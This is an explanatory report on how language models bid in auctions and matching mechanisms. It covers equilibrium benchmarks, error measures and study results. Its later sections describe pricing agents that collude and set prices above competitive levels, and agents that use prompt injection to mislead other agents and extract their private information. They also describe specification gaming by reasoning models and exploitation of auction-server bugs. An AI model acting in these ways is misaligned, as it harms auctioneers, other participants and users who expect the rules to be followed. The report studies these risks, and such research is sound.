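# How Reasoning Training and Scale Change the Way Language Models Play in Auctions and Matching

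## Mechanisms, equilibrium benchmarks and three ways a model improves

Auctions and matching systems are procedures for deciding who gets what. An auction uses bids to choose a winner and set a price, and a university admissions system uses scores and ranked lists to assign places. Economists call such a procedure a mechanism, meaning a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation and, where relevant, payments. Designers have to assume something about how participants will respond to the rules. They usually follow game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and assume that each participant works out what serves it best and does that.

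For most of the field's history, the participants were people and firms. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now act for some of them. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) studies AI agents as market participants and defines them as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments to achieve goals for a human principal.

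Some language models already advise people on applications in matching systems or trade on their behalf. Chinese universities allocate places by exam score and students' ranked preferences, and TechNode's *Tencent launches AI tool for college application advice post gaokao* (2025) described several companies' tools for advising on those applications. Alibaba followed in June 2026 with what it billed as the country's first full-cycle agent for university applications, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026). In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers for a week in a classified-ads market among the company's San Francisco employees.

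Market operators have been warier. Maruccia's *eBay bans AI agents from shopping, but hints at future approved bots* reports that from 20 February 2026 eBay's user agreement bars bots that place orders without human intervention, unless eBay has given permission. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) found that retail sites were split over shopping agents, and that Amazon was among those blocking them.

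Banning agents does not help a designer who wants to admit them or cannot tell them from people. Such a designer needs to know whether an agent that bids in an auction or ranks schools for a client will report the client's preferences truthfully whenever that serves the client best. When it does not, the designer needs to know whether the agent will calculate what to report as well as a textbook bidder would.

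### One auction under two payment rules

Three bidders compete for one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them, called their private value, but not what it is worth to the others. Values are drawn independently, and any value from 0 to 49 is equally likely. The predictions below are for a bidder with a value of 30. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, last revised September 2026) reports how five language models bid in auctions with these numbers, so the predictions can be compared with actual bids.

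Each of the three bidders submits one sealed bid, and the highest bid wins. The winner's payoff is its value minus the price, and a loser's payoff is zero. Only the price rule will vary.

Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the highest losing bid. A bidder who values the item at 30 and bids 30 wins whenever the higher of the two rival bids, h, is below 30. It then pays h and gains 30 − h. If h is above 30, it loses and gains nothing.

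- *A lower bid, say 24.* If h is below 24, the bidder still wins and still pays h, so nothing changes. If h is above 30, it loses either way. The bids differ only when h falls between 24 and 30. With h at 27, a bid of 30 would have won a gain of 3, and a bid of 24 forgoes it.
- *A higher bid, say 36.* Again nothing changes when h is below 30 or above 36. When h falls in between, the bidder now wins at a price above what the item is worth to it. With h at 33, it loses 3.

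Ties have zero probability when values can be any number in the range, so they do not affect the argument. The bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, so bidding below its value cannot lower the price it pays. Bidding 30 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning an action that does at least as well as any other whatever the other participants do. Krishna's *Auction Theory* (2009) states the same result and calls the strategy weakly dominant, because other choices do equally well against many rival bids. A mechanism is strategy-proof when reporting one's true value or preferences is a dominant strategy. The idea also applies to matching, where participants report a ranked list and no money changes hands. Deferred acceptance, a common way of assigning school places, is strategy-proof for the side that makes the proposals.

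In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Truthful bidding is then pointless, since a winner who bids 30 for an item worth 30 gains nothing. The bidder has to shade, or bid below its value. Each step down raises the gain from winning but lowers the chance of it. In lecture notes from Cornell Tech, the problem is to choose the bid x that maximises (v − x)G(x), where v is the bidder's value and G(x) is the chance that x wins. G depends on how many rivals there are, what they are likely to value the item at, and how they turn values into bids, not on the bidder's own value.

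To get from there to a prediction, theorists look for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each participant, each maximising expected payoff given the others' strategies and beliefs about their private information. The proof in the textbook chapter *Auctions* starts from a guess and checks it. Guess that each rival bids two thirds of its value. A bid of b then beats one rival if that rival's value is below 1.5b, which has probability 1.5b/49, and it beats both with probability (1.5b/49)². The expected payoff is

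(1.5b/49)² × (30 − b).

The constants do not affect where the maximum lies, so the bidder chooses b to maximise b²(30 − b). Setting the derivative, 60b − 3b², to zero gives b = 20, which is two thirds of 30. A bidder who expects rivals to bid two thirds of their values therefore does best by doing the same, so no bidder has a reason to deviate.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain if it wins | Expected payoff |
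|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 20 | 1.87 |
| 15 | 21% | 15 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 37% | 10 | 3.75 |
| 25 | 59% | 5 | 2.93 |
| 30 | 84% | 0 | 0 |

With n bidders, the chance of winning grows as b to the power n − 1. The same step then gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, so b = (n − 1)v/n. The bidder with a value of 30 should offer 15 against one rival and 27 against nine. Under the second-price rule, it should bid 30 however many rivals it has.

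To bid 30 under the second-price rule, an agent needs to know its client's value and understand the payment rule. To bid 20 under the first-price rule, it also needs roughly correct beliefs about its rivals. If it has good reason to think that neither rival will bid above 16, its best bid is slightly over 16, and it would overpay by almost 4 if it bid the equilibrium amount of 20.

Uniform values hide some of this dependence, though. If both rivals naively bid their full values instead of two thirds of them, the chance of winning becomes (b/49)², and the best bid is still 20. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a bid of 20 alone whether the model anticipated its rivals' shading or remembered a textbook formula.

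When values are uniform and bidders play the equilibrium, both rules bring the seller the same revenue on average, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the highest possible value, which is 24.5 in the example. This follows from the revenue equivalence theorem. A seller who could count on equilibrium play would have no revenue reason to prefer either rule. The choice matters when the bidders, whether people or models, err more under one rule than under the other.

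The benchmark makes two questionable assumptions. First, it assumes bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, but a client who badly wants the item might rightly want an agent to bid above 20. Second, it assumes the agent pursues only the client's payoff. Shah and colleagues imposed this by telling every model that its top priority was to maximise expected profit, but agents outside the laboratory may behave differently. Prothom Alo's *মানুষের মতো দর–কষাকষি করতে এআই এজেন্টকে প্রশিক্ষণ দিচ্ছে অ্যানথ্রপিক*, a Bengali newspaper report on Anthropic's trials of agents that traded books on behalf of employees, described cooperative agents that sometimes accepted books they ranked lower so that everyone got something. Any measure of distance from equilibrium would count this as an error, but one that better arithmetic would not correct.

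The item must also have a private value to each bidder. If it instead has a single unknown value that is the same for everyone, the benchmark must account for the winner's curse, the loss a bidder makes by ignoring that winning implies its estimate was probably the highest.

### Measuring the distance from theory

Shah and colleagues compare auction formats with the scaled mean absolute deviation, or SMAD. For every bid, take the distance to the bid that theory predicts for that value, ignoring the sign. Average these distances, divide by the average predicted bid, and multiply by 100:

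SMAD = 100 × (average of |actual bid − predicted bid|) / (average predicted bid).

The average predicted bid in the running example is 24.5 under the second-price rule and about 16.3 under the first-price rule. Bids that miss the prediction by 2 on average therefore have a SMAD of about 8% in the second-price auction and 12% in the first-price auction.

A simpler measure is the truth-telling rate, the share of bids or ranked lists that match the participant's true value or preferences, usually with a small tolerance. It suits only strategy-proof mechanisms. In a first-price auction, a high truth-telling rate suggests that bidders have misunderstood the rule.

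These two measures can rank bidders differently. In the second-price auction with private values, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model without reasoning training, had a SMAD of 8.7%, but its truth-telling rate, the share of bids within 2% of its value, was only 30.7%. Its bids usually missed its value by a modest amount. An imaginary bidder that bids its exact value nine times in ten and zero the tenth time, whatever the value, would have a truth-telling rate of 90% and a SMAD of about 10%. It would score far better than GPT-4o on the first measure and slightly worse on the second.

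Neither number shows whether the bids were too high or too low. Of GPT-4o's bids outside the 2% band, 81.3% were too low. In the human experiments that Shah and colleagues use for comparison, 67% of second-price bids were above value and only 6% were below. A seller would much prefer the human bidders. Shah and colleagues put the humans' SMAD at 5.6%, which they reconstructed from published averages.

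The third measure is payoff lost, which is how much less the participant can expect to earn from its actual bid than from the best available one. This is what the client cares about, and it doesn't always grow with distance from the prediction. In the table above, bids of 10 and 30 both miss the first-price prediction by 10, but bidding 10 gives up half of the attainable payoff and bidding 30 gives up all of it. In the second-price auction, a bidder with a value of 30 who bids 27 is 10% off the prediction but loses only about 3% of its expected payoff against truthful rivals, because the mistake does harm only if the higher rival bid lands between 27 and 30.

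Payoff lost is the natural basis for calling an agent a near-rational participant, meaning one whose expected payoff is always within a small stated margin of the best available. A low average loss is not enough, because an average of 3% can include rare bids that lose nearly all of the available payoff.

The measure depends on the opponents, so the same bidding habit can be harmless in one market and expensive in another. It also needs a sensible zero point. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave small models a private value and a menu of five or seven candidate bids, each with its estimated chance of winning, and asked for the most profitable bid. They scored each answer by its utility ratio, the expected profit of the chosen bid divided by that of the best bid on the menu. On scenarios built from eBay closing prices, picking at random scores 0.711.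 An exact calculator using the same estimates scores 0.981, a little short of 1 because the researchers score bids on auctions that were not used to make the estimates. A model with a ratio of 0.75 is therefore barely better than chance, though a reader who saw only the ratio might think it captured most of the value.

The score on that task is also a weak measure of strategic skill, because the task supplies the win probabilities. The model doesn't have to form beliefs about its rivals, which is the hard part of a first-price auction. It only has to multiply and choose a bid, so the source of an error is much easier to find.

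### More scale, reasoning training and a larger thinking budget

When people say that a newer model plays an auction better, they may be describing any of three changes.

*Scale* refers to a model's size and training compute. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so studies often use the developer's product tier instead, treating a "mini" model as small. Product tier is a loose proxy for size, particularly across model generations.

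*Reasoning training* is reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reaching correct answers after writing out a long chain of intermediate steps. It changes the values of the model's parameters without adding any. Training starts with an existing language model and a set of questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or coding tasks that come with tests. The model writes several attempts at a question, and the program checks them. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts, including their reasoning, more likely. This process repeats over many questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same basic steps. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) identifies Group Relative Policy Optimization as the dominant algorithm. It compares each attempt's score with the average for its group and makes attempts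 that score above the average more likely.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the common name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A check on the answer replaces the earlier source of reward, a second model trained to predict human approval.

The best-documented case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with the company's base model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and whether the output followed a set format. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, and it checked earlier steps and tried alternatives more often.

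A model's *thinking budget* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) it may use for reasoning before it acts. It is also called test-time compute or reasoning effort. A user can raise it on a trained model without changing the model's parameters.

DeepSeek's results show how training differs from extra computation at the moment of use, and why their effects are hard to separate. Training raised the model's score to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues then had the trained model answer each question several times and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 86.7% with the same parameters. But training had also made the model write more before answering, so part of the first gain probably came from longer thinking. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one at their default settings therefore changes both the training and the amount of computation.

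The label "reasoning model" adds to the confusion. Guo and colleagues also distilled their model into smaller ones, which means they trained the smaller models on the large model's reasoning. A distilled model writes long chains of reasoning and is called a reasoning model, even though only its teacher may have been trained with reinforcement learning.

The auction studies differ considerably in how well they separate these changes. Shah and colleagues gave all five of their models identical prompts, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between them, but the models differ in almost everything else. GPT-4o dates from August 2024. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, dates from August 2025, belongs to a different product tier, was trained differently and generates lengthy reasoning before each bid. If GPT-5-mini bids closer to equilibrium, a reader may conclude that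 it bids better than GPT-4o, but cannot tell which of these differences was responsible.

Khaleti and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison. They stopped the same model after exactly 0, 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens of reasoning and demanded an answer each time, which isolates the effect of the reasoning budget. They also ran three sizes of one model family, Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which is nearer to changing only size than any comparison across developers. They did not test a model before and after reasoning training, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of that training.

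Another reason to keep reasoning training separate is that it needs answers a program can check, which *Escaping the Verifier* treats as a fundamental limit of the method. Calculating the first-price bid with uniform values is almost exactly the sort of problem this training suits, because it takes a little calculus and has one right answer. There is no answer key for ranking schools for a particular family or guessing how two unfamiliar rivals will bid.

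### Manipulation, collusion and implementation exploits

A designer who worries that capable agents will "exploit" a mechanism may have quite different things in mind, and they call for different remedies.

Manipulation is a permitted but untruthful report that benefits the sender. The bidder who values the item at 30 and offers 20 in a first-price auction is manipulating. So is a student who lists a safe school first because the assignment rule penalises students who miss their first choice. The bid of 20 is also the equilibrium bid, so an agent that moves closer to the theory of first-price auctions will shade its bids more precisely. A designer who wants to prevent this needs a strategy-proof rule, under which no untruthful report can benefit the sender.

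Collusion is coordination among participants, with or without communication, that leaves them better off at the expense of the auctioneer or the other side. Suppose the three bidders in the second-price auction have values of 30, 24 and 12. If all bid truthfully, the first bidder wins, pays 24 and gains 6. If the other two agree to bid zero, the first bidder pays nothing and gains 30, and the three can share the extra 24. The agreement needs no enforcement because, as long as the first bidder bids 30, the second can win only by bidding more than 30, and would then pay 30 for something worth 24. Each bidder is doing the best it can given the others' bids, so the agreement is also an equilibrium.

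Equilibrium play can include bad behaviour such as collusion. The second-price auction has a dominant strategy, but it also has collusive equilibria in which some bidders abandon that strategy without lowering their own payoffs. Strategy-proofness protects against a bidder who misreports alone, but not against a group that coordinates its bids. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which pricing agents built on language models colluded on their own and set prices above competitive levels.

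An implementation exploit is a gain that the designer did not intend to allow, made through a flaw in the software, scoring or enforcement of the rules. For example, an auction server might accept bids for a second after it has revealed the others, or charge the winner nothing if the bid contains a stray character. The flaw can also be in an agent. Prothom Alo reported on research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, which covered more than 180,000 negotiations between agents and found that one agent can mislead another and extract its private information by prompt injection, or planting instructions in the text the other agent reads.

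The equilibrium calculations above don't cover such moves, because the only action they include is a bid. A theorist could model a larger game that includes the server's bugs, but only after someone had found them. An agent's record of bidding 30 under one rule and 20 under the other is therefore not direct evidence of what it would do with a server that accepts late bids.

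## Three views of how more capable models will behave in mechanisms

A designer who sees a new model bid correctly under both price rules might conclude that it will play well in other mechanisms too. Another might suspect that it knows little beyond the well-known answers for those two rules. A third might worry that an agent this good at maximising its payoff will also look for flaws in the rules.

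Researchers have given reasons for all three reactions, labeled here the convergence view, the uneven-competence view and the exploitation view. The researchers don't use these labels themselves, and several hold parts of more than one view.

### The convergence view

Economists were thinking about software participants long before language models. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, introduced mechanism design to readers interested in electronic commerce. Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, set out the current version of this idea, though they end up resisting it. Developers build AI agents to achieve objectives given the available actions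 and information, which is also how economists model market participants.

For language models, the argument runs as follows.

1. The rules of a mechanism, together with assumptions about values, determine the best strategy. Finding that strategy is a reasoning problem, and a program can check the answer.
2. Reasoning training improves models on problems with checkable answers.
3. The skills it builds, such as working in steps and checking them, carry over to mechanisms that were not in the training data.
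4. Errors should therefore shrink as models improve, until most agents play close to equilibrium.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) reads one strand of the literature as suggesting that "model capability pulls play toward equilibrium" and away from human habits. The claim that this effect carries over to new mechanisms needs the most defence, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Reasoning Like an Economist*. They trained a small model on economics questions with known answers, without practice against other players, and hypothesise that solving such problems also fosters strategic behaviour in games. A theorem in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) leads to a similar prediction for agents that meet repeatedly and learn how their opponents play.

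The claim about checkable answers is strongest for strategy-proof mechanisms. In a first-price auction, the answer key depends on an assumption about how rivals will bid, and a program that marks a bid of 20 as correct rewards overpaying if they bid low. A defender of convergence can reply that the problem fades as models improve, because capable rivals will bid two thirds of their values, making 20 the right bid. That reply seems fair for a market full of capable agents, but it helps much less when half the bidders are people.

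Designers have good reason to want this view to be true. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make deferred acceptance practical in labour markets and on matching platforms, where it has rarely been used because people can't easily rank thousands of options. They also expect rational agents to ignore the nudges and puffery that sway human shoppers.

### The uneven-competence view

On this view the improvement is real, but a designer can't extrapolate from one mechanism to the next.

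1. Some mechanisms have solutions that appear in textbooks or take a few lines of algebra. A model can recall or calculate them.
2. Others require the participant to predict particular opponents, to work out what winning would reveal, or to follow a long procedure without a slip.
3. Reasoning training exercises the first kind of skill far more, because tasks of the second kind rarely come with an answer key.
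4. Good play in one mechanism is therefore weak evidence about play in another, and a change in how the same rules are presented may still matter.

The winner's curse shows why reasoning about winning is a separate difficulty. Suppose three bidders compete for an item that is worth the same unknown amount to all of them. Each has an estimate that is equally likely to be 10 too low, exactly right or 10 too high, independently of the others. Every estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is about 6.7 too high on average. With ten bidders, the figure is about 9.8. Each bidder has to correct for this when it bids, before it knows whether it has won. More rivals also mean stiffer competition, which is a reason to shade less in a first-price auction. A model that has learned from private-value auctions to bid higher against more rivals can lose money by doing so here. Shah and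 colleagues argue from the experimental literature that people find auctions that require shading harder than those with a dominant strategy, and that common values add to the difficulty under either payment rule.

It is hard to observe how players predict their opponents. Economists often describe this prediction with level-k reasoning, in which level 0 acts naively and each higher level best-responds to the level below. In the beauty contest, a standard laboratory game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level 0 guesses 50, level 1 guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22. Each extra step of reasoning is visible because it moves the guess closer to the equilibrium of zero.

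In the first-price auction with uniform values, 20 is the best bid against both naive and equilibrium rivals, so bidders at every level from 1 upwards bid 20. An equilibrium bid in this auction is therefore evidence of at most one of these steps of strategic thinking.

Teo, whose reading of the literature supports convergence, hypothesises that a model recognises the type of game and retrieves a level of reasoning that training has associated with that type. On this account, the model doesn't calculate the level from the specific game or revise it over the rounds. Hadfield and Koh raise a related doubt, noting that researchers have done little work on whether AI systems hold stable, well-calibrated beliefs, how they update them, or what they believe about others' beliefs.

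On long procedures, Khaleti and colleagues argue that the value a model loses on their simple bidding menu is probably a lower bound. A model that gets a step wrong when a calculator can check it is unlikely to do better when that step is part of a larger decision with a budget and a client's instructions. They did not test the larger decision. Their argument also makes convergence somewhat less valuable, because where an exact calculator exists, the operator can often just use it and needs the model for the parts that have no answer to check against.

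Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, question whether scale alone can guarantee sound, context-sensitive decisions, and they criticise evaluations that measure only distance from equilibrium. The uneven-competence view also has a weakness, because it can be made to fit almost any result. If a model starts to handle the winner's curse, a defender can say that the solution was already well known. The view makes a real prediction only if its holders say in advance which mechanisms models will find hard. A reasonable list would be those that require predicting opponents, conditioning on winning or following long procedures.

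### The exploitation view

This argument starts from the difference between the game a designer writes down and the one that participants can actually play.

1. Better models, and especially models trained by reinforcement learning, are better at finding actions that score highly.
2. A real market allows more than the intended actions. Agents may meet repeatedly, send each other messages, open several accounts or discover a bug.
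3. Some of these actions pay more than the intended ones.
4. Skill at maximising a payoff doesn't bring with it any reluctance to use them.
5. A more capable agent will therefore use them more, unless something else prevents it. Accurate play of the intended game is no reassurance about the actual one.

The closest research outside economics concerns specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) define it in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. They suspect that reasoning training encourages it even in settings unlike the training tasks. A model may have practised similar tricks in training or generalised from ordinary reasoning about how to score well.

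Hadfield and Koh explain the same difficulty in economists' terms. The reward that a developer specifies, like an employment contract, can't cover every circumstance. An agent may optimise very well without anyone being sure what it is optimising.

Markets create further opportunities for manipulation. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents will make Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, harder to detect, and they expect the incentive to exploit other agents' decision rules to grow. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) raises the concern of collusion in markets where several buyers and sellers can post offers at any time, a format common in finance. Sellers in these markets compete with the same rivals repeatedly, which gives them a chance to coordinate.

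Specification gaming is an imperfect guide to how models will behave in auctions, though. An agent that fakes a result to score well usually fails its own user, whereas one that wins an item cheaply with a late bid may please its client and draw objections only from the auctioneer. Training a model to be faithful to its user would help prevent faked results but might encourage late bidding.

A model that is better at finding exploits also may not use them more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that extra thinking could make exploitation more or less likely. It could give a model a chance to reconsider if the model tends to exploit without thinking and its reasoning is broadly well behaved, but it could also help a model that finds exploits through reasoning.

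Collusion has a similar complication. Hadfield and Koh discuss work suggesting that simpler pricing algorithms settle on high prices because they explore too little. A better optimiser might find that undercutting is profitable and stop colluding. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that coordination is harder to sustain when agents differ in patience, data or algorithm. So the exploitation view's prediction that agents will find more opportunities is better supported than its specific prediction of more collusion.

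### Which claims can be true together

"Convergence" and "exploitation" often describe the same behaviour. In the public goods game that Teo uses, each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of four players. The contributor is 0.6 tokens worse off and the group is 0.6 better off, so contributing nothing is a dominant strategy. Teo counts reports of increased free-riding by reasoning models as evidence of movement towards equilibrium, but a designer who wanted a well-funded public good would call that free-riding exploitation.

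The two views are also compatible when a mechanism has several equilibria. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that theory alone doesn't predict which one the players will reach. If more capable agents do play an equilibrium in the second-price auction, it could be the collusive one, which leaves the seller with nothing.

Accurate play can produce a result the designer doesn't want, even when nobody misbehaves. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) notes that adverse selection unravels a market precisely when buyers reason correctly about it. Suppose used cars are worth between 0 and 100 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and 1.5 times as much to any buyer, but only the owners know the quality. At a price of 60, owners offer only the cars worth less than 60 to them. Those cars are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to a buyer. Buyers would also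 lose on average at any other positive price, so a careful buyer never buys. A naive buyer assumes that the average car on offer is worth 75 and pays 60. This buyer loses 15 on average, but the cars go to people who value them more. Replacing naive buyers with accurate agents would prevent these losses, but the cars would no longer be sold.

Uneven competence and exploitation can also occur together. Reasoning training commonly uses coding tasks, and many implementation exploits are coding problems. A model could therefore get better at spotting a bug in the auction server while remaining poor at correcting for the winner's curse.

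But a designer can't accept both the general form of convergence and the claim that large gaps will persist in the mechanisms on the hard list. A designer who accepts the exploitation view also can't treat good play in the intended game as evidence of good behaviour outside it.

### Where the predictions differ

| Question | Convergence | Uneven competence | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How general is the improvement? | It reaches most mechanisms, including unfamiliar ones | It stops at known or easily computed solutions | It extends to actions outside the intended game |
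| What causes it? | General reasoning skill | Recall and better calculation | Training that rewards whatever scores highly |
| Does it extend to predicting others? | Yes, along with everything else | Much less | Yes, and it helps agents coordinate or take advantage |
| Does exploitation rise with it? | Not in the form a designer would rely on | Only where the flaw suits skills the model already has | Yes, unless something blocks it |

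Making high values more common in the first-price auction would test how general the improvement is. Suppose there are still three bidders, but the chance of a value below x is (x/49)² instead of x/49. The chance that a bid b beats both rivals now grows as b⁴, and the equilibrium bid becomes four fifths of value. A bidder with a value of 30 should offer 24. A model that still applies the rule "two thirds with three bidders" will offer 20 and lose about a fifth of its attainable payoff against equilibrium rivals. The convergence view predicts that capable models will make the adjustment. A defender of uneven competence could accept success here, since the algebra is short, but would expect errors once the model had to infer the distribution from a few past auctions.

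People who agree that models are converging disagree about the cause. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, suggests that models from different developers share strategic competence because they learned from similar formal and logical material in pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text. He attributes their willingness to cooperate mainly to each developer's training process. If he is right about competence, a model should already play well before reasoning training, and that training should add little. Zhou and colleagues would expect training on problems with checkable answers to make a clear difference. Comparing the same model before and after reasoning training could distinguish between these explanations, if the researcher also controls the thinking budget.

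To test how well a model predicts others, researchers need a game in which a player who considers only its own payoffs will play badly. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) uses an uneven version of matching pennies, where this is true of both roles. For example, suppose Row earns 3 if both players choose their first action and 1 if both choose their second, while Column earns 1 whenever the choices differ. In equilibrium, Row plays each action half the time, even though the first can pay more, because any lean would let Column win more often. Column chooses its first action only a quarter of the time, which leaves Row indifferent between its two actions.

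Testing whether exploitation rises with capability takes more care, since a weak model may leave a flaw alone only because it can't find it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that models without reasoning training struggle to make progress on some of the more complicated tasks in their study, and so can't game them. An increase in exploitation after training could therefore reflect greater ability, greater willingness or both. An auctioneer loses the same amount of money either way, but instructing the model to leave the flaw alone can only affect its willingness.

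## Auctions: where reasoning models reach the predicted bid and where they do not

Shah and colleagues tested five language models in seven auction formats. GPT-5-mini, the only one with reasoning training, bid almost exactly as theory predicts in sealed-bid auctions with private values. Its bids were much further from the prediction when the item had the same unknown value for every bidder, and it never completed an auction in which the price rose step by step. These results appear to match what the uneven-competence view predicts, although the common-value experiment is a less reliable test than its scores suggest.

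Each auction had three bidders, all running the same model, so GPT-5-mini bid only against copies of itself. In the sealed-bid formats, each bidder wrote a plan of up to 100 words before bidding, so even the models without reasoning training did some thinking in writing. Those models were GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the researchers class as large, and Meta's smaller Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

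### Private values and sealed bids

Three of the seven formats are sealed-bid auctions with private values. Two are the first-price and second-price auctions described earlier, with values between 0 and 49. The third is a second-price auction with affiliated values, in which each bidder's value is a shared component between 0 and 29 plus a personal one between 0 and 20. A bidder with a high value can infer that its rivals probably have high values too, but truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy.

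The scores below are scaled mean absolute deviations, so zero means a perfect match with theory.

| Sealed-bid format | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | Humans (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 38.2% | 27.6% | 0.1% | 24.8% |
| Second-price, independent values | 54.9% | 8.7% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 53.1% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 9.3% |

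GPT-5-mini's first-price score is 0.08% before rounding, an average miss of just over a cent on predicted bids that average about $16. All 87 of its first-price bids and 86 of its 87 second-price bids fell within 2% of the prediction.

The improvement over GPT-4o is worth much more to a client in a first-price auction than in a second-price auction. GPT-4o's first-price errors were mostly overbids. With a value of 30, overbidding by its average error would mean offering about 25.5 instead of 20 and losing roughly 27% of the attainable payoff. In the second-price auction it mostly underbid, and its average error there would mean bidding about 27.4 instead of 30 and losing only about 2%. These figures assume that every error is average-sized, so they understate the cost of rare, large errors.

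Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also overbid in the first-price auction, with scores of 24.1% and 27.1%. Three models from three developers therefore scored within four percentage points of one another, so GPT-5-mini's near-zero score is unlikely to be just an ordinary difference between developers. The difference between models is less clear in the second-price auction, where Gemini scored 3.0% without reasoning training, closer to truthful bidding than the human score.

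Llama did worse in the second-price auction than in the first-price auction, even though only the second-price auction has a dominant strategy. This is odd if the score measures how hard a format is. A bidder that offered 45% of its value under both rules would have an error score of 55% in the second-price auction and about 33% in the first-price auction, close to Llama's results. Most of Llama's errors were underbids in both formats, so it may have bid low without taking much account of the payment rule.

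The human column needs some caution because it is based on simulated bids. Published auction experiments rarely include individual bids, so the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to summary statistics, such as the share of people who bid above value, and simulated bids from it. They use the results to rank formats and compare the direction of errors, but warn against comparing levels. In the first-price row, for example, the human score comes from auctions with five bidders, where the equilibrium bid is 80% of value but people bid essentially their full value, according to an appendix. GPT-4o gets a similar score with three bidders by bidding about 85% of its value. The scores are similar even though the human bidders keep almost nothing when they win and GPT-4o keeps about 15% of its value.

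### The rising price

An auctioneer can also run a second-price auction as a clock auction. The price starts at zero and rises by 0.5 at each tick, and every bidder chooses to stay or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. Staying until the price reaches one's value is a dominant strategy, and people follow it more reliably than they bid truthfully in sealed-bid auctions.

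With affiliated values, GPT-4o's deviation from the predicted bid also fell, from 10.7% in the sealed-bid auction to 0.8% in a clock auction that announced when rivals left and 0.5% in one that did not. The evidence for the other models without reasoning training is weaker, because several of their clock auction results are based on fewer than ten usable bids.

GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy outright but did not complete the tick-by-tick clock procedure in any run. Shah and colleagues therefore have no clock bids for it and exclude both clock formats from its statistics.

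A bidder with a value of 26 has to say "yes" about fifty times and then "no". This requires little strategy, so the failure probably has little to do with game theory. The model may have treated a statement of its strategy as a full answer when the software required a decision about the current price. An interface that accepted a standing instruction might have solved the problem.

For a client, though, the result would have been the same as not entering the auction. This is some support for the uneven-competence view, in which long procedures are among the things models will find hard. The support would be stronger if the model had tried to follow the procedure and made a mistake partway through.

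### The winner's curse

In the two common-value formats, the item had a single unknown value drawn from the range 20 to 29. Each bidder received a signal equal to that value plus random noise between −20 and 20.

On average, three random draws divide the range of the noise into four equal parts, so the lowest, middle and highest draws average −10, 0 and 10. The highest of the three signals therefore overstates the value by 10 on average. With n bidders, the average overstatement is 20(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven.

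Suppose all three bidders bid their signals. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own signal and loses 10 on average. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the middle signal, which equals the item's value on average, so it breaks even. With more bidders, the winner can expect to lose money in a second-price auction too. With seven, for example, the second-highest signal is 10 too high on average.

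Experiments with people suggest that the missing step is working out what winning implies about the rival's information. Avery and Kagel ran a second-price auction in which each of two bidders sees a number between 1 and 4, and the item is worth the sum of the two. A bidder who sees 1.5 may reason that the other number is 2.5 on average, and bid 4. But if the rival reasons the same way, the bidder wins only when the rival's number is below 1.5, and then pays at least 3.5 for an item worth less than 3.

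In equilibrium, each bidder bids twice its own number. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that inexperienced bidders bid about 1.13 times their number plus 2.64. These bids were statistically indistinguishable from the naive rule of adding 2.5 to the number, and clearly different from doubling it.

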